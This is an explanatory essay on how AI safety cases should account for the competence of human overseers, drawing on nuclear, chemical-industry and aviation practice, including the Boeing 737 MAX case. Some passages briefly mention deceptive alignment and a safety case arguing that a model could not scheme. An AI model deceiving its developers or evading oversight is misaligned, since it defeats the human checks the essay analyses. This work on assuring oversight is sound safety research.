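# How AI safety cases should account for the competence of human overseers

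## What is a safety case, and what does it claim about the people overseeing an AI system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in the United Kingdom write safety cases, and AI developers have recently begun to write them too. Many safety cases rely in part on an overseer, a person whose job includes noticing and correcting an AI system's errors before, during or after it acts. The overseer's credit is the reduction in risk that the safety case attributes to the overseer. For example, a hospital gives a radiologist credit when it counts on the radiologist to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Its safety case is weaker than it looks if the radiologist is out of practice or not paying attention.

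### Where safety cases come from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) credits the original concept to Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. Either way, Cullen's inquiry brought safety cases to the North Sea.

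On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha oil platform set off a series of fires, and 167 people died. When the government published Cullen's report on the disaster in November 1990, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised it for Parliament. He said that the platform's workers and managers had not been adequately trained or prepared for a major emergency, although government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults (Hansard, 1990). Cullen proposed that each operator should submit a written argument for the safety of its installation to a regulator that could withhold acceptance, and should then audit whether its staff followed the arrangements.

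Regulations followed in 1992, requiring operators to demonstrate that they managed safety adequately and had cut the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed their early effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) and reported evidence of a substantial fall in risk. However, the figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, and only nine of the 21 companies surveyed acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Thirty years later, Habli and colleagues note critics' complaint that the method lacks robust evidence. They also accept that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan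 in 2006.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is structured roughly like a tree, with a single claim at the top. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A safety case for such a tool might begin with the claim that it is acceptably safe for use in one hospital's emergency department. That claim is too broad to check directly, so the writers divide it into smaller ones, perhaps that the tool misses few bleeds, that a radiologist notices most of those it misses, and that the correction reaches the ward before the patient comes to harm. An argument explains why these smaller claims together establish the larger one. At the bottom of each branch is evidence, such as the radiologists' scores on a set of test scans. Some claims are assumptions, which have nothing beneath them because the writers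 have chosen, with reasons, to take them as given. The radiologist's branch would need several, such as that the number of scans per shift stays the same as during the test.

A defeater is a specific doubt that undermines a claim in a safety case if nobody answers it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how to handle one. A reviewer attaches the doubt to the part of the tree that it concerns. The doubt might be that the test scans contained many bleeds, while a real shift contains few. That claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top, because a parent claim is supported only when everything directly beneath it is supported. The safety case's writers must then investigate. If they show that the doubt is mistaken, the case survives and keeps a record of the doubt for later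 readers. If the doubt is sound, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk.

Weak claims about people can get through this process easily. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe treats a justified assumption as true, and its automatic evidence check confirms only that the evidence is present. Human reviewers have to judge the evidence's merit. For example, a certificate showing that every radiologist had attended a course would pass the automatic check, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether attending the course means that a radiologist will spot a missed bleed at four in the morning.

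### Safety cases for AI

Habli and colleagues at the University of York designed the BIG argument to connect the separate parts of an AI safety case. It is balanced because it considers safety alongside other values such as privacy, integrated because it treats technical and social matters together, and grounded because it builds on established safety engineering. An ethics argument is at the top, followed by an argument about the whole system in which the AI works, and then by arguments about the model itself, with one version for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models. Human oversight falls mainly under the system argument, which lists it as a risk control alongside redundancy and monitoring. The ethics argument is also relevant to oversight, because staff who do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system cannot oversee it properly, and weakening this control may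 undermine confidence in the entire safety case.

The top claim of the system argument covers the system's whole operational life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, on this point. In their view, these cases mostly argue, after development has finished, that nobody has found anything dangerous in the model. An aircraft, they say, is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Their worked example starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and considers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, it sets out controls during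 development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every control. Habli co-wrote both papers, so they represent one school of thought. Even so, the principle implies that a test of overseers' skill in the week of the launch cannot by itself support a claim about the system's whole operational life.

The people around an AI system have often been studied less than the technology. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects on the safety of AI and robots. Only one, a project on AI in ambulance response, applied a method for understanding the wider work system, in which workload, staffing levels and the mix of skills all affect how people use the technology. The projects all came from one research programme and are not a survey of industry, but ordinary developers are unlikely to have done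 better, because the programme existed to study safety assurance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' intentions. According to the review, the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight consisted of in practice.

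### Four jobs for an overseer

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which specific people, assigned to the task, monitor the system and intervene when necessary. This definition covers quite different jobs. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, these jobs give overseers different information and workloads, so "human in the loop" is a very imprecise description of an overseer's role.

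**Approving actions beforehand.** AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, often stop to ask the user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. An approver can stop an action by refusing, but may see too little to know when to refuse. Someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in a detail the plan leaves out. Whether approval counts as oversight is also disputed. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any result from one who corrects the process from outside, and they call only the second an "overseer". They argue that taking part builds familiarity but can reduce a person's critical distance. A safety case has to account for approvers whether or not they count as overseers.

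When a person **watches live**, the system acts without waiting for them, but they can halt or override it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the example of the safety driver in an autonomous car. The driver must recognise unsafe driving early enough to stop the car or avoid a collision.

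**Reviewing afterwards.** In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. A reviewer has more time than a safety driver, but the system has already acted. A reviewer's correction prevents harm only if someone can still reverse the error or if the correction leads to a change that prevents later errors.

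**Taking over.** When the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do, a person continues the task. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and note that the person must be aware enough of the situation for control to pass safely. The person must also be able to do the task.

People do other useful things before an AI system starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, lists setting limits on the agent and drafting a plan with it. Both may reduce the number of errors the agent makes, which is different from catching them. When one person holds several jobs at once, Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

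### Training, skill and vigilance

A safety case might rely on an overseer's training, skill or vigilance, and each needs its own evidence. Training is the instruction and practice a person has received, which attendance records can establish. Skill is the current ability to do the task to a given standard, which only a performance test can establish. Vigilance is sustained attention to work in which errors are rare. A good score on a short test is weak evidence of vigilance, because people become less likely to detect rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

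Adelard lists competences that operators of AI systems in nuclear work would need, including knowing how AI systems fail and being able to do the task, in a sense, by hand. In the same document, Adelard recommends further research to define those competences, so the standard for overseers in nuclear work was still unsettled in March 2026.

Three other terms describe how an overseer's contribution can shrink. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Deskilling is a person's loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. Drift is gradual change in people, models, workload or practice that makes a safety case's assumptions false.

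### A formula for the overseer's contribution

Adelard holds that supervision works only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state. Gaube and colleagues likewise make error detection depend on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Before any of this matters, the error has to reach a person. A simple formula combines the three steps:

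remaining harmful errors = errors made × (1 − coverage × detection probability × intervention probability)

Coverage is the share of the AI system's harmful errors that reach a person. Detection probability is the chance that an overseer who sees a harmful error recognises it. Intervention probability is the chance that someone stops or reverses a recognised error before it does harm. The product of the three is the share of harmful errors that oversight removes, which measures the credit given to oversight.

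Suppose that the head-scan tool makes 100 harmful errors a year and that coverage is 0.5, detection 0.8 and intervention 0.9. Fifty errors reach the radiologist, who recognises 40 of them. The hospital corrects 36 in time, so 64 of the 100 remain. The table compares this starting point with possible improvements.

| Illustrative situation | Coverage | Detection | Intervention | Errors remaining per year |
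|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.0 |
| Better training | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 57.3 |
| Perfect detection | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 55.0 |
| Full coverage, original skill | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28.0 |
| Full coverage and better training | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 14.5 |

Training that raises a radiologist's detection rate from 0.8 to 0.95 is a large improvement in skill, but it prevents only about seven more errors a year. Showing every error to a radiologist of the original skill prevents 36 more than at the start. Even a radiologist who never missed anything would leave 55 errors, because half of the total never reach a person. Once every error is shown to a radiologist, the same training prevents about twice as many errors, 13.5 a year. The value of training therefore depends on what the organisation shows its overseers and on what power they have to act on it.

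Each factor needs its own measurement. Evaluators can estimate detection by placing known errors, called seeded errors, in an overseer's work and measuring the share that the overseer misses. That share is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions.

The factors in the formula are often not independent. Full coverage may give the radiologist far more scans to read, which may reduce detection. In the example, the extra coverage would stop helping only if detection fell by half, to 0.4. The result also depends on which cases the radiologist sees. Suppose that half of the tool's errors are obvious, with a detection probability of 1.0, and half are subtle, with a probability of 0.6, so that the average is still 0.8. If the hospital's procedure sends only the obvious errors to the radiologist, 55 errors remain, and if it sends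 only the subtle ones, 73 remain. A similar problem is dependence, the tendency of two checks, human or machine, to fail on the same cases.

The formula gives a trivial error the same weight as a fatal one, and it leaves out errors that overseers introduce themselves, for instance by overruling a correct result. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can add inaccuracies and biases of its own. The formula also describes only a single period. If an update raised the tool's errors from 100 to 120 a year and the radiologist's detection rate fell from 0.8 to 0.7, about 82 errors would remain, but an unrevised safety case would still report 64.

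## When does a nuclear safety analysis count an operator's action?

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has decided when a power plant may rely on a person to prevent an accident. By default, it expects machines to provide most of the protection. Engineers designed most reactor safety systems to start automatically, and the NRC's original reviews allowed only a few limited operator actions, each with its own justification. A company that later wants to count a new operator action in its safety analysis must show that its staff can carry it out under accident conditions.

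### Two cases of poorly justified credit

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) alerted companies that more plants had recently begun counting on operators to do work that automatic systems had previously done, often without adequate thought about human performance. At one of them, Prairie Island, a test in November 1995 showed that an emergency intake line could not draw as much river water as the plant's design required. The company decided that after an earthquake its operators would shut off cooling water to non-essential equipment. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour. The NRC objected that nobody had evaluated the canal for this purpose, and that operators who forgot a step or took a wrong one could cause failures that nobody had analysed. It took enforcement action, including a civil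 penalty.

In the second case, at Salem Unit 2, the evidence was better but still inadequate. The company had tested real crews, but on an easier task than the one its safety analysis relied on. After a leak of reactor coolant, the plant's emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the crew has to switch the pumps to recirculated water, which takes more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company changed the procedure in a way that left operators less time, and it assumed that they would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The task is hardest when a particular valve fails to close by itself. The company's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews whose performance supported the new timing had never had to deal with it.

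When the NRC reviews such a proposal, it typically considers nine matters, including the exact actions required, the conditions and routes operators will face, their procedures and training, and the information they will use to judge whether to act and whether the action worked. Reviewers also consider how operators would recover from a credible mistake and how long that would take. An American industry standard that the NRC uses in these reviews adds a stricter condition. It allows an operator to perform a safety action only where one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design limits.

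### Feasible actions and reliable actions

The NRC's fullest account of when an operator's action counts came from its rules on fire. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of sets of shutdown equipment that were supposed to back each other up. In 1980 the NRC issued rules requiring plants to keep such equipment apart. Plants could use a barrier able to resist fire for three hours, or they could install fire detectors and automatic suppression along with either a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of space free of combustible material.

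In the early 1990s, Thermo-Lag, a common fire barrier material, was found not to withstand fire for as long as required. Instead of replacing it, some plants planned, without the NRC's approval, to send workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire. When the NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rules, an industry representative answered that the practice was widespread. The NRC began writing a rule to permit such actions under set conditions, but dropped it because it would not have greatly reduced the number of plants asking for exemptions. The NRC kept the conditions as guidance for its reviewers in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007).

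The guidance sets a high standard because the worker's action takes the place of a wall or a sprinkler system, and both are fairly reliable. An action is feasible if the plant has shown that someone can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. The NRC gives the example of an action that succeeds once in three attempts, which shows that it is feasible but not that it is reliable.

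Much of the evidence that an organisation might offer for human oversight shows only that it is feasible. If a radiologist in a demonstration notices a bleed that the AI tool missed, the hospital learns that a radiologist can catch such an error, but not how often its other radiologists would catch one on an ordinary night.

### What the plant has to show

**Time.** Analysts compare the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the first cue to the point at which harm follows if nobody acts. The time required includes noticing the cue, working out what to do, finding the procedure and any tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking the result. An action is feasible if the time required, as measured in a demonstration, fits within a cautious estimate of the time available. To be reliable, the action also needs spare time, because a demonstration leaves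 out much of what can delay people in a fire. For example, a door may be locked, a valve wheel may be stiff, there may be smoke in the air or water on the floor, or the worker may be on the far side of the plant when the fire starts.

**Indications.** Instruments must show operators that they need to act, what to do and whether it worked. The NRC tells reviewers to look for changes that set off no alarm, such as a valve closing and only switching the indicator from one lamp to another. Operators are more likely to miss such a change, so the plant should compensate, for example by posting someone to watch the equipment. Fire can also damage the instruments. Readings that share a power supply may all be wrong at once and still look normal, so operators need an independent way to check them. In an AI safety case, this criterion applies to coverage as well as detection.

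Every action the analysis counts needs a written procedure, and everyone who might have to perform the action needs training on it. Operators should not have to find and study a seldom-used procedure during a fire. The training has to prepare them for events that don't follow the expected sequence and let them practise the action, wearing breathing apparatus if they might need it.

**Staffing.** Every shift needs enough qualified people with no conflicting duties. The analysis cannot count on a member of the fire brigade to operate valves during the same fire. The same rule would exclude much AI oversight, since a software developer who approves an agent's actions is often doing other work at the same time.

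A nuclear company should not rely on an operator's action until a crew has successfully demonstrated it. At least one established crew, chosen at random, has to carry out the action in conditions as realistic as safety allows. The company may not restrict the choice to recently trained crews or lay out the tools beforehand. Crews have to repeat the more complex demonstrations periodically, partly because the plant may have changed. If a later attempt fails, the company has to correct the problem or go back to physical protection.

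Other criteria concern the surroundings and the equipment. For example, plants should generally not count actions in places exposed to the fire, and radios have to work in the noise.

The demonstration is the weakest part of this scheme because a single crew may represent all the crews. The NRC relies on spare time to allow for differences between crews. Spare time helps a crew that is slow or that notices its own mistake, but it does little for a crew that misreads the situation and never starts the action. Only training and instruments protect the plant against that failure, and one successful demonstration is poor evidence of how often either will fail.

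### How six experts chose a time margin

In 2004, while still working on its rule, the NRC tried to determine how much spare time would give high confidence of a low probability of failure. A search had found no data that the agency could use directly, so it brought together six experts, including inspectors, a former reactor operator, and specialists in fire risk and human factors. The panel met twice, in April and May.

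The panel worked through imagined fires. The first threatened to open relief valves and let coolant escape, and a worker had to reach a cabinet and pull the right fuses. The organisers assumed that 20 minutes were available and that a crew had taken nine minutes in a demonstration, five to detect and locate the fire and four to deal with the fuses. Each expert privately estimated how many extra minutes the crew might need in a real fire, and the answers ranged from one to 30. The experts then explained their reasoning to one another and estimated again, and five of the six added between nine and 12 minutes. Doubling the demonstrated time gives 18 minutes, which is less than the 20 available, so the action would pass.

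| Imagined task | Time in demonstration (minutes) | Experts' estimates for a real fire (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses before the valves open, first estimates | 9 | 10–39 | 1.1–4.3 |
| The same task, after discussion | 9 | 18–27 | 2.0–3.0 |
| Pull fuses after the valves have opened | 4.5 | 12–29.5 | 2.7–6.6 |
| Realign a cooling system | 24 | 28–46 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Realign it after valves have closed by themselves | 32 | 43–60 | 1.3–1.9 |

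The estimates for pulling fuses after the valves had opened came from a rushed session at the end of the first meeting, with no second round, and the table omits one expert who started from a different base time. During the second meeting, before turning to the last task in the table, the experts agreed to account for many of the worst difficulties separately, so the margin had less to cover. Analysts would assume the worst credible fire when calculating the time available, and the demonstration would include breathing apparatus and distant starting positions. The panel then set the margin so that the time available would be at least twice the time taken in the demonstration.

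The figure rests on the judgement of six people, and the organisers thought the results too limited for strict statistical analysis. The NRC acknowledges that expert panels can suppress minority views and give a dominant member too much influence. It included the exercise in the 2007 guidance as an illustration and said that a factor of two is not a requirement. The general idea that people underestimate how long things take has better support. In one extreme case, staff expected a complex set of actions to take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

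A time margin is also a useful test for an AI safety case, because it can show that an overseer couldn't intervene, whatever their skill. If an AI agent carries out a command one second after showing it on the screen, training won't enable a person to stop it.

### Turning training into a number

The fire guidance leads to a yes-or-no decision on whether to count an operator's action. Plants also carry out probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. These assessments need a human error probability for every operator action they include. Human reliability analysis is the family of methods for estimating those probabilities.

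SPAR-H is one of the simpler methods, and regulators and companies use it widely. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, gives a nominal error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out which valve has failed, and 0.001 for an action, such as closing the valve. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and the way the organisation works. Each rating has a multiplier, which is one if the rating is nominal.

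Take a diagnosis in which every factor is nominal except perhaps training:

- With nominal training, the error probability is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or one failure in 100.
- With poor training, it is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or one failure in ten.
- With excellent training, it is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one failure in 200.

Poor training therefore raises the error probability far more than excellent training lowers it. The effect is smaller for a simple action, where poor training triples the error probability from 0.001 to 0.003. If the task needs both a diagnosis and an action, the analyst adds the two probabilities, which gives 0.011 with nominal training and 0.103 with poor training.

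When several factors are bad, plain multiplication can produce nonsense. Suppose that the operator is poorly trained (10), has barely enough time (10) and is under high stress (2). The combined multiplier is 200, and 0.01 × 200 gives an impossible probability of 2. For cases with three or more unfavourable factors, the manual supplies a correction:

error probability = (nominal probability × combined multiplier) ÷ (nominal probability × (combined multiplier − 1) + 1)

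Here the result is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67. The operator would be expected to fail two times in three.

These figures look more precise than they are. An analyst can rate someone's training as poor because it lasted less than six months, without measuring what that person can do. The manual also gives no clear account of where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) set out to trace them in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Most of the multipliers go back to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) described for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

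The NRC has developed a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA. It gathered the data behind the method from plant operations, simulators, laboratory experiments and work outside the nuclear industry, although some entries are still expert judgements. The NRC also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the technical basis for how the method converts working conditions into error probabilities.

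None of this justifies using 0.01 as the error probability for a person who oversees an AI system. SPAR-H's nominal rate for diagnosis assumes a trained plant operator with adequate procedures and instruments. The radiologist in the earlier illustrative example missed 20 of every 100 errors shown, which is 20 times the nominal rate. The method's structure is the useful part, because it makes the analyst state which conditions the estimate depends on and how much the estimate would change if one of them got worse.

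### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Organisations often respond to a fallible checker by adding another. If each checker misses one error in 100, and the two fail independently, both will miss only one error in 10,000. In practice they often miss the same errors, because they have had the same training, are looking at the same confusing display, or trust each other to have been careful.

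THERP has five levels for this dependence, from zero to complete. The formulas for the three middle levels are easier to follow if one imagines dividing the cases where the first checker fails into two groups. In the first group, the cause of that failure is certain to make the second checker fail too. In the other, the second checker fails with the usual probability, N. At low dependence, one case in 20 is in the first group, so the chance that the second checker fails after the first has failed is 1/20 + (19/20) × N, or (1 + 19N)/20. At moderate dependence, one case in seven is in the first group, which gives (1 + 6N)/7, and at high dependence half are, which gives (1 + N)/2.

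With N = 0.01 for both checkers, the results are as follows.

| Dependence | Chance that the second checker fails after the first has failed | Errors that both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | 0.51 | 51 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 100 |

Even low dependence makes a joint failure about six times as likely as multiplying the two error rates would imply. Improving the second checker barely helps, because the shared failures remain. If training cut that person's own error rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance that they fail once the first checker has failed would drop only from 0.060 to 0.051 under low dependence. A hospital would gain more by making the two checks different, perhaps by giving the second radiologist an earlier scan of the same patient and hiding the first radiologist's conclusion.

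Dependence distorts the result less when the checkers are individually weak. Suppose each of two radiologists misses 20 of every 100 errors they are shown. Together they would miss four if they were independent, about five under low dependence, six under moderate and 12 under high.

The weights of one in 20, one in seven and one in two have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. In a model the NRC published in 2021, analysts instead work out how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. If the first radiologist missed a bleed because the image was blurred, the second will have the same difficulty, but if the first was tired, a rested colleague may do much better. The THERP formulas are still useful as a warning, but no formula can supply the rate at which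 an AI system's checkers miss the same errors, so a safety case for the system should measure it.

### The cap on credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries use a simpler method. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident and give each one a probability of failure. One safeguard may be an operator who responds to an alarm. By convention, engineers assume that the operator will fail at least one time in ten, so the response can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most. IEC 61511, the industry's international standard for automatic safety systems, sets the same limit for an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard's requirements for safety systems, and many alarms come from such control systems.

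Suppose a fault occurs once every ten years and would cause an accident if nobody responded. Crediting the operator with the full factor of ten brings the estimate down to one accident in 100 years. If the company's target is one in 10,000 years, it has to get the remaining factor of 100 from equipment or a different design.

Even this credit applies only if the alarm is independent of the fault that caused the problem, the correct response is clear, and there is time to complete it. Training helps an operator qualify for the credit but does not raise the maximum. Under SPAR-H, a well-supported operator has an error probability of about 0.011 for a diagnosis followed by an action, so the cap treats that operator as about nine times as likely to fail. The cap may be unfair to an excellent crew, but it prevents a company from using an optimistic estimate of its staff to avoid installing a safety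 system.

### When analysts disagree

The main criticism of human reliability analysis is that different analysts reach different answers. In SPAR-H, two analysts who disagree only about whether the operators' training is nominal or poor will produce diagnosis error probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. Analysts may also disagree about which errors are credible or how strongly two actions depend on each other. On the 2004 panel, six experts' initial estimates for one simple task ranged from one to 30 extra minutes.

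Two research programmes, the International HRA Empirical Study and a later American one, tested the methods by comparing analysts' predictions with what real crews did in simulators. Results varied between methods and between teams of analysts using the same method, so choosing a better method would not remove all the disagreement. The NRC has also compared the main methods with its 2005 guidance on good practice, recording each method's strengths, limitations and data sources. That comparison can show that a method is thorough, but showing that its predictions are right requires testing them against crews' performance.

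Defenders of the methods can reply that a safety decision often needs only a bound on the probability of human error. Several of the practices described above set such bounds. The cap on alarm response applies no matter how skilled the operator is said to be. The good-practice guidance set a minimum for the probability that a whole series of human actions fails, because multiplying many small probabilities can give an implausibly low result.

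The most severe bound assumes that the person always fails. *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (2000), a Brookhaven National Laboratory report for the regulator, the NRC, recommends this approach. Analysts set the human error probability to 1.0 and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is small, the action needs no human-factors review. If it is large, reviewers examine the task, staffing, training, procedures and tests in detail, and the company has to keep monitoring performance so that the conclusions stay valid. Analysts can carry out this first step without agreeing on the operator's true error rate.

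The same reasoning would apply to the hospital, whose AI tool made 100 harmful errors a year, with coverage of 0.5 and an intervention probability of 0.9. Suppose one analyst puts the radiologists' detection probability at 0.7 and another at 0.9. About 69 errors a year would remain by the first estimate and about 60 by the second. If the hospital can tolerate 75, the disagreement does not affect the decision. If it can tolerate only 65, the safety case depends on which analyst is right, and the hospital has to measure its radiologists' performance before it claims the credit.

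## What must pilots prove before an aircraft's certification can rely on them?

The safety argument for an airliner depends on both aircraft certification and pilot licensing. To get a new design certified, a manufacturer has to show that the aircraft is safe with a trained crew at the controls, so it makes assumptions about what the crew will notice, what they will do and how quickly. Licensing then has to ensure that pilots meet those assumptions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees both. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the licensing rules that national authorities apply. Airlines test every pilot repeatedly, whereas a nuclear plant may rely on a demonstration by one crew.

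### What certification assumes about the crew

Three American rules cover most of the assumptions, and EASA's standards for large aircraft have counterparts with the same numbers.

Section 25.1302 requires the manufacturer to show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment they use, can safely perform every task it is intended for, including when they use it with other equipment. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the rule aims to reduce errors that a cockpit's design encourages and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make.

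Section 25.1523 requires the manufacturer to set a minimum crew size that is sufficient for safe operation, given each person's workload and how easily they can reach the controls. Where the operating rules require two pilots, the assessment has to cover what happens if one of them collapses.

Under section 25.1309, engineers sort failures by severity, and the worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be. A "major" failure, which might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control, may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The category depends partly on how the crew is expected to respond. A fault that would destroy the aircraft without pilot action may count as major rather than catastrophic if the manufacturer can assume that the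 pilots will deal with it.

Certification can rely heavily on that assumption. Suppose such a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, as the major category allows. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion flight hours, pilots must fail to respond to no more than one in 10,000 faults. Under the chemical industry's cap on credit for answering an alarm, the lowest failure rate an analysis could assume would be one in ten.

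Aviation regulators do not ask manufacturers to calculate the probability of crew error. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. European guidance lets manufacturers rely on a crew's action if an evaluation shows that pilots can perform it without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The decision is therefore close to yes or no, and its reliability depends on how closely the evaluation resembles a real emergency.

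### What licensing tests

An airline pilot needs a type rating, a qualification to fly one type of aircraft or a group of closely related models. To earn it, the pilot studies the aircraft's systems, trains in a simulator and passes a test. In Europe, the pilot must then meet several recurring requirements.

| European requirement | Usual interval | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Recent experience | Previous 90 days | Makes three take-offs, approaches and landings in the aircraft or an approved simulator |
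| Airline's proficiency check | Six months | Handles emergencies, normally in a simulator |
| Type rating check | 12 months | Flies set manoeuvres within numerical limits |
| Line check | 12 months | Flies an ordinary route while an examiner watches |

American rules also require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Under the traditional American programme, captains take a proficiency check every 12 months and must have had either another check or simulator training within the previous six months. Many large American airlines instead use their own FAA-approved programmes.

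The European type rating check sets specific pass standards. Pilots should generally stay within 100 feet of the correct altitude. With all engines working, they should hold their heading to within five degrees and their speed to within five knots. After a simulated engine failure, they can be up to ten degrees off heading, and up to five knots too slow or ten knots too fast. A pilot who fails more than five items has to repeat the whole check. The examiner can use some judgement to allow for turbulence and the aircraft's handling.

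These checks give much stronger evidence than a certificate of attendance, but mostly about events that pilots expect. In a NASA study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots problems such as a stall and an engine failure, both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly. The pilots coped well with the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones varied much more.

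European airlines can replace the six-monthly and yearly simulator checks with evidence-based training. Pilots complete at least two simulator modules a year, and instructors grade general competences such as communication, decision-making and workload management across varied scenarios, which the airline chooses using data from accidents, routine flights and training. A pilot who has only memorised the usual engine failure should find this training harder to pass than the checks it replaces.

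### The response Boeing assumed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It was the latest version of a jet first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger than those on earlier versions and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

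MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, the software would push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by America's National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions that Boeing made about such a malfunction:

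- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example with the trim switches.
- They would follow the emergency procedure that they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for its other aircraft, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Based on these assumptions, it classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major. It expected pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which ends with the crew switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and trimming by hand.

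The time allowed was about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traced the figure to FAA guidance for test flights. The guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in four seconds. Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that.

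JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the panel could find no studies supporting these times. The three-second figure dates from the 1960s or earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It was also an instruction to test pilots, who know which fault is coming, to wait before responding. Manufacturers turned this instruction into a prediction about airline pilots on routine flights. The FAA required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

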